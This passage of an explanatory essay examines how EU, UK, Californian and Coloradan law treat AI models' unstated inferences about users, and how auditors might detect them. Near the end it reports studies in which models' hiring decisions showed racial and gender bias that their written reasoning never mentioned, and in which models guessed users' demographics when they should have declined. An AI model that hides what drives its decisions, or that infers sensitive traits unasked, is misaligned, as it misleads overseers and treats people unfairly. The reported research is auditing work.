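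*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explained that under this text a company could process personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. It would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. The Council, which represents EU governments, also specified that safeguards and the right to object apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis.

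The privacy organisation noyb rejects this account of the safeguards. In *AI* (2026), it called the change a "digital expropriation" and argued that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over users' rights. It pointed out that the provisions the Council cites, Articles 21 and 24, would apply even if Article 88bis did not mention them.

Because the new article includes the word "operate", it covers Anna's conversation as well as the model's training. If companies must still weigh the interests properly, Article 88bis would confirm that running a chatbot can serve a legitimate interest, but the operator would still have to meet the necessity test in *Mousse*. If noyb is right that companies would almost always win, Anna would have little chance of challenging the inference on this ground.

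The right to object might be a gain if, as Cornelißen reported, it would apply whatever the legal basis. Anna could then object even when the operator relies on her contract, which she can't do now. On noyb's reading, the reference to Article 21 adds nothing. Either way, the right is weaker than the unconditional one in the Commission's text. In *Mousse*, the Court held that a right to object has no bearing on whether processing is necessary, so it can't justify an inference the operator did not need.

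The reform also contains an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data in AI systems. Cornelißen described it as covering sensitive data that incidentally end up in training data. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, noted that the exception would still allow sensitive data to remain in AI systems.

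This exception probably would not cover a representation of Anna's race. That representation comes from her surname in a prompt, and the May draft expressly excluded data that companies collect through prompts while a system is in use. A rule about outputs would also be a poor safeguard against unstated inferences, because a model could represent her race, change its advice accordingly, and still comply by not mentioning race. According to Barczentewicz, the May draft went further and required protection against "inference" as well as disclosure.

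Another amendment would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. An early draft allowed a refusal if the company could demonstrate abusive intent. EDRi wanted to add that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. Anna's request is exploratory because she can't know what the model inferred until the operator tells her.

None of these changes is law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026) records that EU leaders had called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026. A draft report by two European Parliament committees largely preserves the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

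## Would a right to reasonable inferences settle the matter?

None of the GDPR's rights quite fits Anna's complaint that a correct guess about her gender influenced the career advice she received. In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences for complaints of this kind. A company would have to show that certain large-scale inferences about people were reasonable before drawing them, and people could challenge those inferences afterwards. This would help Anna only if her case were serious enough to qualify and someone had established what the model was inferring.

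### Why inferences get weaker protection

Wachter and Mittelstadt trace the problem to the CJEU's view of what data protection law is for. In cases such as *YS* and *Nowak*, the Court treated it mainly as a way for people to check that an organisation obtained and used their data lawfully. People who think an organisation has judged them wrongly must usually rely on the law governing that decision, such as immigration law or exam rules. They accept that this made sense in those cases, since it would be odd for a data protection authority to re-mark an accountancy exam. But private companies are often not bound by comparable rules when they assess people, so someone they misjudge may have no remedy.

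They did not expect the GDPR's general principles to fill this gap either. In their reading, the accuracy and relevance requirements seem to cover only the data that go into an analysis, and companies can state their purposes so broadly that almost anything is relevant. They also argued that explaining a conclusion does not justify it. A bank can explain exactly how it concluded that an applicant was unreliable without having had a good reason to think so.

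Later rulings have eased some of these complaints:

- **Status:** the CJEU has said that personal data include information that results from processing. A survey of the field, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), treats inferences about identifiable people as personal data and includes embeddings in its examples.
- **Sensitive inferences:** since the 2023 Meta judgment, a company can no longer avoid Article 9 by showing that it did not intend to infer a sensitive trait.
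- **Decisions:** *SCHUFA* widened the rules on automated decisions, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gave people a right to a usable explanation of them.
- **Necessity:** in *Mousse*, the Court tested for itself whether a railway needed its customers' titles. That case concerned information that the company collected on a form, however, not something it inferred.

None of these rulings requires a company to show in advance that an inference is reasonable. The right to correction also remains limited. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises *Nowak* as letting people correct errors in the record of an assessment but not the assessment itself.

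### Which inferences would qualify

The right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose covers only "high-risk" inferences, which meet two conditions. First, the inference invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is very likely to. Second, it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it for an important decision. They borrow the test of importance from Article 22, but they also include decisions in which humans take part.

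The article is inconsistent about how the conditions combine. One passage joins them with "and", while a later one says that either is enough. The later passage adds that requiring both might set the threshold too high, but leaves the matter open to debate. The choice makes a large difference to unstated inferences:

| Inference | Invasive or damaging? | Hard to verify and used for an important decision? | Covered if either is enough? | Covered if both are required? |
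|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's gender, in a chat about careers | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| Anna's race, represented because of her surname | Arguably | No | Arguably | No |
| A user's politics, in X's recommender | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A repayment score that a lender relies on | Often | Yes | Yes | Often |

Anna's case probably meets neither condition. She can easily say whether she is a woman, and she can ignore the advice. Context could change this, because the same inference might be very invasive for a transgender user who has told nobody. "Suited to nursing" is an opinion, so it is harder to verify than "female", but it would meet the second condition only if someone used it for an important decision, such as whom to hire.

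### The three justifications

For an inference that qualifies, the company would have to explain in advance:

1. why the source data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

Suppose Anna applies for an engineering job and mentions ballet in her application. The employer's software gives her a low score, partly because its model represents her as female.

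Wachter and Mittelstadt would judge the use of source data by weighing the damage to privacy or reputation against the expected benefit, and they do not want companies to make that judgment alone. Anna chose to mention ballet, so using it is less intrusive than tracking her mouse movements, which is one of their examples of a questionable source. But ballet can also be a proxy for gender, and Wachter and Mittelstadt would require companies to disclose how far their inferences rely on proxies for sensitive attributes.

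The company fails on relevance, because Anna's gender has no bearing on whether she can design a bridge. To show reliability, it would need accuracy figures for its own system, since accuracy varies with the model and the clues. But even perfect accuracy would not make gender relevant to engineering. Under the proposal, an inference can be accurate and still unreasonable, which is the core of Anna's complaint.

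German law once contained a similar duty. From 2010, section 28b of the Federal Data Protection Act required companies that calculated scores about people's future behaviour to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. They could not base a score solely on someone's address, and they had to tell the person if they used it at all. The provision shows that legislators can write such a duty for a particular sector.

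After the company had drawn an inference, the person could challenge it as inaccurate, irrelevant or based on unsuitable data. Wachter and Mittelstadt give the example of Jessie, whom a company classifies as a homeowner. Jessie can prove otherwise, and the company would presumably correct the entry because it wants accurate data too. Jade, whom a company expects to default on a loan, can only offer further information and try to persuade the company, which would not have to agree. An applicant in Anna's position might therefore win the argument about relevance and still not get an interview.

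### Justifying what nobody chose to infer

The proposal works best when a company intends to infer something. A credit agency knows that it is predicting repayment, so it can explain why and defend its method. Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to disclose at least the "intended content or purpose" of their inferences. The chatbot's operator could truthfully answer that it did not intend to infer anyone's gender, and it would then have nothing to justify.

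One solution is to apply the duty to the result the company chose to produce. The employer's software company intended to score applicants, so it would have to justify the score and the influence of ballet on it. It could measure that influence by changing the hobby, without examining any activations. This approach fits the article's emphasis on the outputs of an analysis and would often be enough for Anna. It works less well for an embedding that one program passes to another, because the output is a list of numbers that nobody can assess for relevance. A company could also show that its scores predict job performance well overall without discovering that gender contributes to them.

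Alternatively, the law could require companies to look for unintended inferences. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, a student essay (Ogbogu, 2026), proposes audits of what models can infer about people's health, politics or finances from ordinary interactions. Ogbogu recognises that developers may not foresee such inferences and that there may be no record of them. But a duty based on what a model can infer would be very broad. Almost any large language model can guess gender on request, so nearly every operator would report the same thing, whether or not its model did this in ordinary use.

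A narrower duty would start from a list of traits, such as those in Article 9 plus gender, age and class. Before launch, the operator would test whether the model represents these traits without being asked to and whether they change its answers, as in a thorough impact assessment. The operator would then have to justify or remove any trait that changes the answers. A careers website that rents its model from an AI company would need that company's help, and steering may not remove a trait cleanly.

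The right to challenge an inference has the same gap, because Anna can't contest a guess she doesn't know about. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would settle what a company has to prove once someone has identified an inference, but it would still need a separate duty to find inferences that nobody chose to draw.

### Secrets, thoughts and standards

**Trade secrets.** Companies may refuse to justify their inferences because the details are commercially valuable. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is not generally known, is valuable because it is secret, and whose holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt think this definition covers most inferences about customers. During drafting, the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended guaranteeing people's rights of access and correction in the directive's operative text, but legislators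 mentioned those rights only in the preamble.

This objection is weaker than it was in 2019, because under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, courts and authorities can examine disputed information without publishing it. A company could justify its inferences to them in the same way.

**Freedom to think and speak.** Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones tells a neighbour, who is a data scientist, about his pickup truck. The neighbour trains a model on public data, finds that owners of such trucks tend to vote Republican and correctly infers how Jones votes. Mainz sees no violation because each step was legitimate, even though Jones wanted to keep his politics private. Mainz adds that if inferences could violate rights, so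 could thoughts, yet a racist thought violates nobody's rights until it leads to discriminatory conduct.

On this view, a model that represents Anna as female has not violated her privacy, because she willingly told it about ballet. But the argument concerns a moral right to privacy, while the GDPR also restricts what companies do with data they obtained legitimately. Mainz also assumes the inference is correct, so the argument does not cover a woman whom a model represents as a man. And the comparison with private thought fits poorly when a company's model immediately uses the inference to decide what to tell someone.

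Freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business still limit how strong a right lawmakers could create. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge both limits, which helps explain why a successful challenge would not force a company to change its opinion. Leaving that decision to the company makes the right easier to reconcile with those freedoms, but also weaker.

A duty to justify every inference would be unworkable for a model that computes thousands of numbers per token. Limiting the duty to high-risk inferences and large-scale use would exclude most inferences and let companies experiment before launch. Companies could also include the justification in the impact assessments that some of them already need, although Wachter and Mittelstadt would accept this only with enough outside review. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the administrative burden, since the EU's current reform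 aims to reduce compliance costs.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed standard for a reasonable inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt admit that a challenge can succeed only if the company has broken some rule, and that without standards "decision-makers will never be in violation of the law". They propose developing standards sector by sector, including minimum thresholds for testing before and after launch. This is realistic for credit, where lenders can compare predictions with repayments. But a general-purpose chatbot gives advice on careers, recipes and chest pain, so it belongs to no single sector. Even within one sector, statistics can show how often an inference is right, but not whether it is acceptable to draw it.

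### Regulating use and harm

Other scholars would put less weight on an inference's content and more on its consequences. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls special protection for sensitive data a "dead end" because the categories are arbitrary, their borders are blurred and companies can use ordinary data as proxies for them. Solove argues that once the law also protects data that allow sensitive inferences, nearly all personal data become sensitive, and most organisations are already breaking the law. He would instead make protection proportionate to the harm and risk.

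Under this approach, it would no longer matter that Article 9 lists race but not gender. A regulator would treat inferences about either as serious in software that screens job applicants and much less serious in film recommendations. The regulator could compare a system's results for men and women without first deciding whether activations are personal data.

India's data protection law contains a rule of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that an organisation must keep data accurate and complete if it is likely to use them for a decision affecting the person, regardless of where the data came from. According to the survey, this trigger suits inferences better than one based on the data's origin. A job applicant's score would clearly trigger the duty, but a suggestion in a chat might not.

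Aggarwal (2024), in *autonomy v autonomy in information*, also favours targeting harmful uses, because restricting inferences themselves would sacrifice benefits that may appear only later. Aggarwal presents this as one option that may suit some sectors better than others. But some harms are hard to measure, such as the combined effect of many stereotyped career suggestions, so regulators who act only on proven harm may act too late. Solove's inclusion of risk partly addresses this problem, but someone then has to estimate the risk, and for unstated inferences that may again mean examining the model.

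### Regulating the power to infer

*Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) argues that the law relies too heavily on individuals' control over their own data. People can't anticipate which innocuous details will be revealing, and machine learning makes predictions about them using many other people's data. *Harm and power in the information economy* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) makes a similar point by comparing items of data to pieces of a puzzle, where we may know which pieces we handed over but not what picture a company has assembled from them.

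Anna knew she was mentioning ballet and could have left it out. But she could not have known how strongly a model would associate ballet with women, because that association came from other people's writing.

Solow-Niederman would therefore look at the triangle between people, the organisations that collect their data and the organisations that process it to draw inferences. Regulators could set conditions that the careers website must meet before passing Anna's message to the AI company, or place duties on the AI company directly, instead of waiting for Anna to send an access request. This approach suits unstated inferences well because it puts responsibility on the organisation that can detect them.

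It also affects useful research, since the same methods can reveal a customer's politics or an early sign of disease. Ohm (2021) notes in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of the article, that Solow-Niederman recognises that inference can advance science as well as cause harm, but leaves some of the hard questions about telling the two apart to later work. A regulator would still need a standard for which inferences to prevent, so this approach does not avoid the problem of defining "reasonable".

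### Equality law

Equality law already prohibits some of the treatment Anna is complaining about, and it does not depend on the definition of personal data. If an employer's software rejects women because they are women, it makes no difference whether the model stored a label, represented gender for a millisecond or linked ballet directly to low scores. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that a company can build a profile from anonymous data or other people's data and then apply it to someone. Data protection law gives that person little say over the data behind the profile, but anti-discrimination law may still help.

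Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Indirect discrimination can cover a model that never represents gender. If an operator's salary tool disadvantaged women because of the topics they tend to discuss, they could complain about the result without proving that the model inferred their gender.

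The evidence is also easier to obtain. Anna could send the same question many times with different names and hobbies and compare the answers. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side generally has to prove there was none. The operator might then have to investigate its own model.

But equality law applies only in certain areas of life and to certain characteristics. The EU's directive on sex discrimination at work covers access to vocational guidance, but whether a chatbot's career suggestion counts is untested. EU equality directives cover ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation to varying extents, but not political opinion. X's recommender could therefore represent millions of users' politics without breaching those directives. Article 9 of the GDPR does protect political opinions, but not gender.

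Someone may also object to an inference that doesn't lead to worse treatment. A user who has kept their sexual orientation private may not want an embedding to represent it, even if doing so changes nothing they see. Equality law offers them little, whereas data protection law might let them have the embedding deleted. Equality law therefore complements a right to reasonable inferences but can't replace it.

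### What people find acceptable

If scholars can't agree on what is reasonable, lawmakers might ask the people concerned. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports an initial survey of 155 EU residents and a study in which another 303 adults from 19 EU countries used a tool to see what GPT-4o associated with their names. For each feature a participant picked from a list of 50, the tool had the model complete sentences about that person, using the first two letters of the true answer mixed in with random letters. GPT-4o was right about sex or gender in 94.4% of cases and about sexual orientation in 82.9%, but its average accuracy across all the selected features was 45%.

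People can want control over information even when they don't feel wronged by its existence. The participants did not regard 87% of these outputs as privacy violations, yet 72% of participants wanted to be able to erase or correct what the model generated about them.

The 87% figure also depends on what the tool's users chose to test. People in the initial survey had worried most about their phone number, medical conditions and home address, but fewer than 3% of those who used the tool selected phone number or medical condition. Many chose harmless features such as hair colour. A low rate of complaints about hair colour is weak evidence of how people would react to a guess about their health.

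Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, tested more personal inferences on a much smaller group. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States supplied their chat histories, and a separate program drew inferences about their identity, character, relationships and goals. The participants rated their comfort with 215 of these inferences at about 4 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Average comfort was 1.74 for the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising.

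Twenty-two of the inferences that made them uncomfortable were inaccurate, including one that treated a single request as a lasting habit. Another 15 were accurate but still uncomfortable, for example because they touched on gender identity or unpublished research. A right to correction would help only with the inaccurate inferences.

Who would use an inference mattered more than anything else the researchers measured about access:

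| Use of the inference | Average comfort out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose relevant advertisements | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools act for the user | 2.34 |

Neither study examined a deployed chatbot's activations. Staufer and colleagues tested what GPT-4o associates with a name, and Monteiro and colleagues' program may have drawn inferences that ChatGPT would not. The participants also saw each inference written out, whereas Anna has not seen hers. A person can't judge whether a guess is acceptable without knowing that it exists or what it changed.

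Even a large and representative survey would not set the legal standard. The definition of personal data doesn't depend on whether anyone is offended, and a person who is comfortable with an inference can't waive someone else's rights. Wachter and Mittelstadt reject "user expectation" as a justification because a practice can become normal without being fair. Stereotyped career advice, for example, would still be unreasonable if people grew used to it.

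Their views can still count as evidence, because people's reasonable expectations matter under the GDPR when a company weighs its legitimate interests against theirs. Monteiro and colleagues' results would modestly support an operator's use of an inference to improve its answers, but would give much less support for passing it to an advertiser.

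## How do the United Kingdom and US states treat inferred data?

The right to reasonable inferences is only a proposal, but California and Colorado already have privacy rules that explicitly mention inferences, and the UK's data protection authority has published a test for them. The state rules and the UK test give clearer answers than the GDPR about inferences that a company writes down. They are harder to apply to unstated inferences because all three refer in some way to how the company uses an inference or intends to use it.

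### California: inferences that create a profile

Since January 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act has applied to large businesses and to companies that trade heavily in personal information. It covers information that someone could reasonably link, "directly or indirectly", with a particular consumer or household. Its examples include gender, race, and inferences that a business draws from other listed information "to create a profile about a consumer".

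In *Opinion No. 20-303*, Bonta and Lee (2022) responded to a state assembly member on behalf of the Attorney General, who helps to enforce the Act. They concluded that people can demand to see inferences that a business generated itself. They noted that people have a right to information collected "about" them, which is broader than information collected from them. Their examples of inferences include "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter".

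Under the opinion, a business must disclose an inference that meets two conditions. First, the business must have drawn it from the kinds of information listed in the Act, whether public or private. The list covers Anna's name and probably also her message, under a broad category such as online activity. Second, the business must have used the inference to create a profile, which the opinion equates with predicting "a salient consumer characteristic". This excludes inferences used for purposes other than "predicting, targeting, or affecting consumer behavior".

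In one of the opinion's examples, a business works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to complete a delivery, then deletes it. The Attorney General would not require the business to disclose that zip code, provided the business had not used it to predict anything about the customer. The chatbot's operator could cite this example because activations also serve a single exchange and then disappear. But "female" is itself a characteristic, and if steering shows that it changed the advice, Anna can argue that the system predicted it and used it to influence her.

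The operator could reply that nobody created a profile. The opinion deals with labels that companies deliberately produce and often sell, and it does not consider a system that makes an inference nobody requested and acts on it. Even if Anna won this argument, an access request would probably give her little, because the right covers inferences that a business holds and the activations would no longer exist.

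A stored embedding fits the wording much better. YouTube's embeddings are meant to predict what people will watch, which is plainly predicting consumer behaviour. Bonta and Lee also read the regulations as requiring a business to answer requests in a "meaningful and understandable way". A list of 1,152 numbers would not meet that requirement, but Bonta and Lee did not consider whether a company would have to build a probe to give a better answer. A company could keep the algorithm itself secret, but it could not simply call the whole embedding a trade secret, because it would have to prove that the particular inference was one.

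### A system "capable of outputting" personal information

In 2024 California also legislated on the forms personal information can take. An early version of Assembly Bill 1008 listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as a possible format. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), industry associations objected that weights are mathematical values and contain no personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner made a similar argument less than a month later. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, compared language models to zip files and warned that a business could use a model to compress personal information and send it to a buyer.

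Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace "model weights" with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information" to make the clause clearer. The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024 (Francis, Do and Gray, *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*), and it took effect on 1 January 2025 (EPIC, *California Legislative Session Roundup*).

The new wording depends on what a system can output, so it does not matter that Anna's chatbot never mentioned her gender if it could guess it on request. A model trained to refuse may still be capable of guessing, though its operator could dispute that. X's recommender is a harder case because it outputs suggested accounts, not political positions. But the list of formats is open-ended and includes compressed files, so an embedding that condenses someone's history could still qualify.

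In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo for the state's privacy agency, Mahoney (2024) described the amendment as restating existing law, under which people can already ask to see, correct or delete personal information in AI systems. If so, the amendment stops the operator from arguing that a neural network is the wrong format for personal information, but it does not make activations personal information. Anna would still have to show that they contain information about her and, on the Attorney General's reading, that the operator used it to create a profile.

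The legislators were also thinking about training data that models can reproduce, which concerns weights more than activations. The industry association CCIA (2024) complained that the bill did not define "AI systems".

### Colorado: inferences deleted within a day

Colorado's rules come closest to addressing short-lived inferences. Companies there need consent to process sensitive data, and the rules extend this to "sensitive data inferences". *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-2.02* defines these as inferences that a controller makes from personal data and that "are used to indicate" racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation, or citizenship. The list omits gender, as Article 9 does, but it also omits political opinions, so the consent rule would not cover the political direction in X's recommender. The Colorado Department of Law's *Version 2 of Proposed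 Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) keeps sensitive data inferences within the definition of sensitive data and proposes no change to the consent rule.

The department explained its approach in its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. Companies can infer sensitive information from ordinary data, often without people knowing, but asking for consent before every such inference could be a heavy burden. The rule in the Colorado Department of Law's *Code of Colorado Regulations* therefore exempts inferences about people over 13 from the consent requirement if the company meets four conditions:

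1. The purpose of the processing would be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context.
2. The company permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or of finishing the processing, whichever comes first.
3. It does not transfer, sell or share the inference with any processor, affiliate or third party.
4. It uses the data and the inference only for the purpose it has disclosed.

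The company must also describe the inferences and its deletion schedule in its privacy notice. It must record in a data protection assessment how it deletes the inferences and verifies the deletion.

The exemption for deleting inferences implies that the rules cover even those that last less than a day, since they would not otherwise need an exemption. A Colorado operator would therefore find it hard to argue that activations are too brief to be covered.

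Suppose Anna's surname triggers a representation of race. Ordinary activations and a cache that the operator clears after a few hours would both easily meet the 24-hour limit. An embedding that the system refreshes every 24 hours is a borderline case, but replacing it with a new one that encodes the same trait would hardly count as permanent deletion.

The third condition is awkward for a careers website that rents its model, because the AI company that computes the activations is probably the website's processor. The website could argue that it never had the inference and so never shared it. A strict regulator might answer that the processor still has the inference.

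The notice requirement is a bigger obstacle. An operator that has never tested whether its model infers race can't describe that inference in its privacy notice, so it can't use the exemption, even if the activations disappear quickly. Unlike the GDPR's right of access, this requirement gives companies a reason to examine their models' activations for such inferences.

An operator needs the exemption only if it has made a sensitive data inference, and the definition does not settle whether activations are "used" to indicate race. The operator could deny that anyone used them that way. In one of the rules' examples, location data become sensitive when a company uses them to infer that someone visited a mosque and holds certain religious beliefs, which sounds like a deliberate act. Another example is worded more loosely and covers browsing data that "infers" someone's sexual orientation. If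 removing the race direction changes the model's advice, Anna could argue that the later layers used it as an indicator of her race.

Colorado's right of access is broader because it is not limited to sensitive traits. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* cover inferences and "derivative data" that a company "has collected and maintains", and require the company to avoid "incomprehensible internal codes" in its replies. The word "maintains" excludes activations that no longer exist, but a company that had stored Anna's activations could not send her the numbers alone.

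These rules don't work well for people who have never used the service. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that a company can't get consent from someone it doesn't know. If Anna's chatbot represents her colleague Tomás Ferreira as Portuguese, the operator has no practical way to ask for his consent first.

### Naming the inference behind a decision

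Colorado may soon go further for important decisions such as hiring and lending. Its new law on automated decisions applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as California's regulations on the subject (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would require a company to identify any inference that was among the principal reasons for an adverse decision, along with the data behind it. The draft gives the example of an employer rejecting an applicant because of socioeconomic status inferred from the applicant's employment history and location.

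This duty isn't limited to a list of protected traits, so it would also cover an inference about gender. The draft also treats a company as breaking the law if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision. If software rejected Anna's job application mainly because its model represented her as female, the employer could not defend itself by saying it had never looked for such an inference. Career advice in a chat would probably not be such a decision.

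The details may change. The department issued an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that some provisions were "operationally infeasible" and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations.

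### The United Kingdom: what the company intends

The UK kept the GDPR's wording, including Article 9, after it left the EU. But UK courts do not have to follow the CJEU's judgments on sensitive data, which date from 2022 onwards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, also interprets the same wording more narrowly than the CJEU does.

Some information clearly reveals a protected trait, such as a statement that Mr X is married to Mr Y. Under the ICO's *What is special category data?*, less direct information is sensitive if the organisation intends to infer such a trait or to treat someone differently because of that inference. This applies regardless of how confident the organisation is in the inference.

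The ICO used to give more weight to how certain an inference was. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Publishes New Guidance on Special Category Data* described an earlier version of the guidance, which covered inferences made with "a reasonable degree of certainty" but not an "educated guess". Even then, certainty did not matter if the organisation intended to make the inference. The ICO stopped focusing on certainty on 9 April 2024, but said its underlying policy had not changed.

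The ICO and the CJEU now agree that an inference can be sensitive even if it is wrong, but they disagree about whether intention matters. In one ICO example, a social media user posts from a place of worship. The post alone is unlikely to be sensitive data, but it becomes so if the platform chooses to infer the user's religion or to target advertising on that basis. The CJEU would ask whether the post allows a conclusion about the user's religion, regardless of the platform's intention.

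The British test sensibly lets a company keep a staff directory of surnames without needing an exception under Article 9. It also excludes most unstated inferences. It would cover the sensitive labels that X's advertisers reportedly used, but probably not a political direction that X's recommender learned by itself. Anna's operator never meant to infer her race, so the representation that her surname triggers would probably not be sensitive data in the UK.

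The guidance does not cover an operator that tests its model, finds that race changes the advice and launches it anyway, so the position is less clear. Knowing about different treatment is not quite the same as intending it. If a regulator treated that knowledge as intention, an operator would be safer not testing, whereas Colorado gives operators an incentive to test.

The ICO's guidance partly supports each side on whether activations are personal data. It treats a genetic sample as personal data only once someone analyses it, which supports the operator's comparison with untested blood. But the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, draft guidance updated on 31 March 2026, applies data protection law when a system makes inferences about a group and links them to a specific person, even someone who was not in the training data. A model that associates ballet with women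 and then represents Anna as female does something similar.

The guidance does not bind courts, and the ICO's *Special category data* says it is under review after a change in the law in June 2025. British judges might also look beyond the operator's ultimate aim, as the High Court did in *Bridges* when it considered the face templates of passers-by.

The table below assumes that Anna's activations disappear after the model answers, that steering shows they influenced the answer, and that the operator never looked for either trait.

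| Law | Key test for inferences | "Female", inferred from ballet | Race, inferred from her surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | What the data allow someone to conclude | Arguably personal data, but not sensitive | Probably sensitive, if personal data |
| UK GDPR, as the ICO reads it | Whether the operator intends the inference or different treatment | Arguably personal data, but not sensitive | Probably not sensitive |
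| California | Whether the inference helps to create a profile | Arguably covered, but nothing left to disclose | The same |
| Colorado | For sensitive data, whether the inference is "used to indicate" a listed trait | Arguably personal data, but no consent needed | Consent needed if the test is met, because without a notice the 24-hour exemption fails |

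## Can outside auditors detect unstated inferences?

The comparison of EU, UK and US law assumed that a steering test had shown that Anna's gender or race influenced the chatbot's answer. Someone has to run that test, and it requires access to the model's activations, which most outsiders lack. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, noted that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models that companies had not yet released. Auditors with less access can still gather evidence, but it answers different questions:

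| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | The ability to send many messages | A cue changes the answers | The cue may matter in situations nobody tested |
| Direct questions | The same | The model can produce a guess when asked | It may represent the trait but decline to guess |
| Written reasoning | The model's explanation of its answer | The explanation mentions the trait | The trait may affect the answer without a mention |
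| Source code | The operator's programs | Engineers built a label or field for the trait | A learned representation has no name in the code |
| Probes | Activations | Someone can read the trait from the activations | The model may encode it in another layer or form |
| Steering and editing | The ability to change activations | The chosen direction affects the answers | Other directions may carry the same trait |
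| Translation into text | Activations and a trained translator | The model may represent the trait | The translator may leave it out |

### What the answers can reveal

In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor sends a chatbot the same request many times and changes only one cue. Half of the messages might mention ballet and half boxing. If the chatbot suggests nursing more often when the message mentions ballet, the cue has changed the advice.

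Chatbots vary their answers at random, so a handful of conversations proves little. Suppose a chatbot suggests nursing to 50% of ballet dancers and 40% of boxers. An auditor would need about 385 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Detecting a gap between 50% and 48% would take nearly 10,000 of each.

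In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) audited models' hiring decisions. They gave the models real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. They also instructed the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the test, the models treated the groups almost equally.

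The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. This is the opposite of the bias Anna would fear when applying for an engineering job.

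An auditor who had run only the simple version would have cleared these models. The bias also appeared or disappeared with small changes to the task. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6–9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but bias returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. A negative result from paired prompts therefore applies only to prompts similar to those tested.

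The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Where the models favoured one group, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of either trait in its reasoning. An operator that monitors its chatbot by reading such explanations could miss the same problem.

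### Asking the model directly

An auditor can also ask the model who it thinks the user is. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions without any explicit demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They asked each model to infer the author's gender, race, socioeconomic status, education and whether the author lived in a city or the countryside. The right response was to decline, so the researchers counted how often each model guessed anyway:

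response rate = questions on which the model chose a group / all questions

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Some models were cautious about only some traits. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rarely guessed race or gender but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions.

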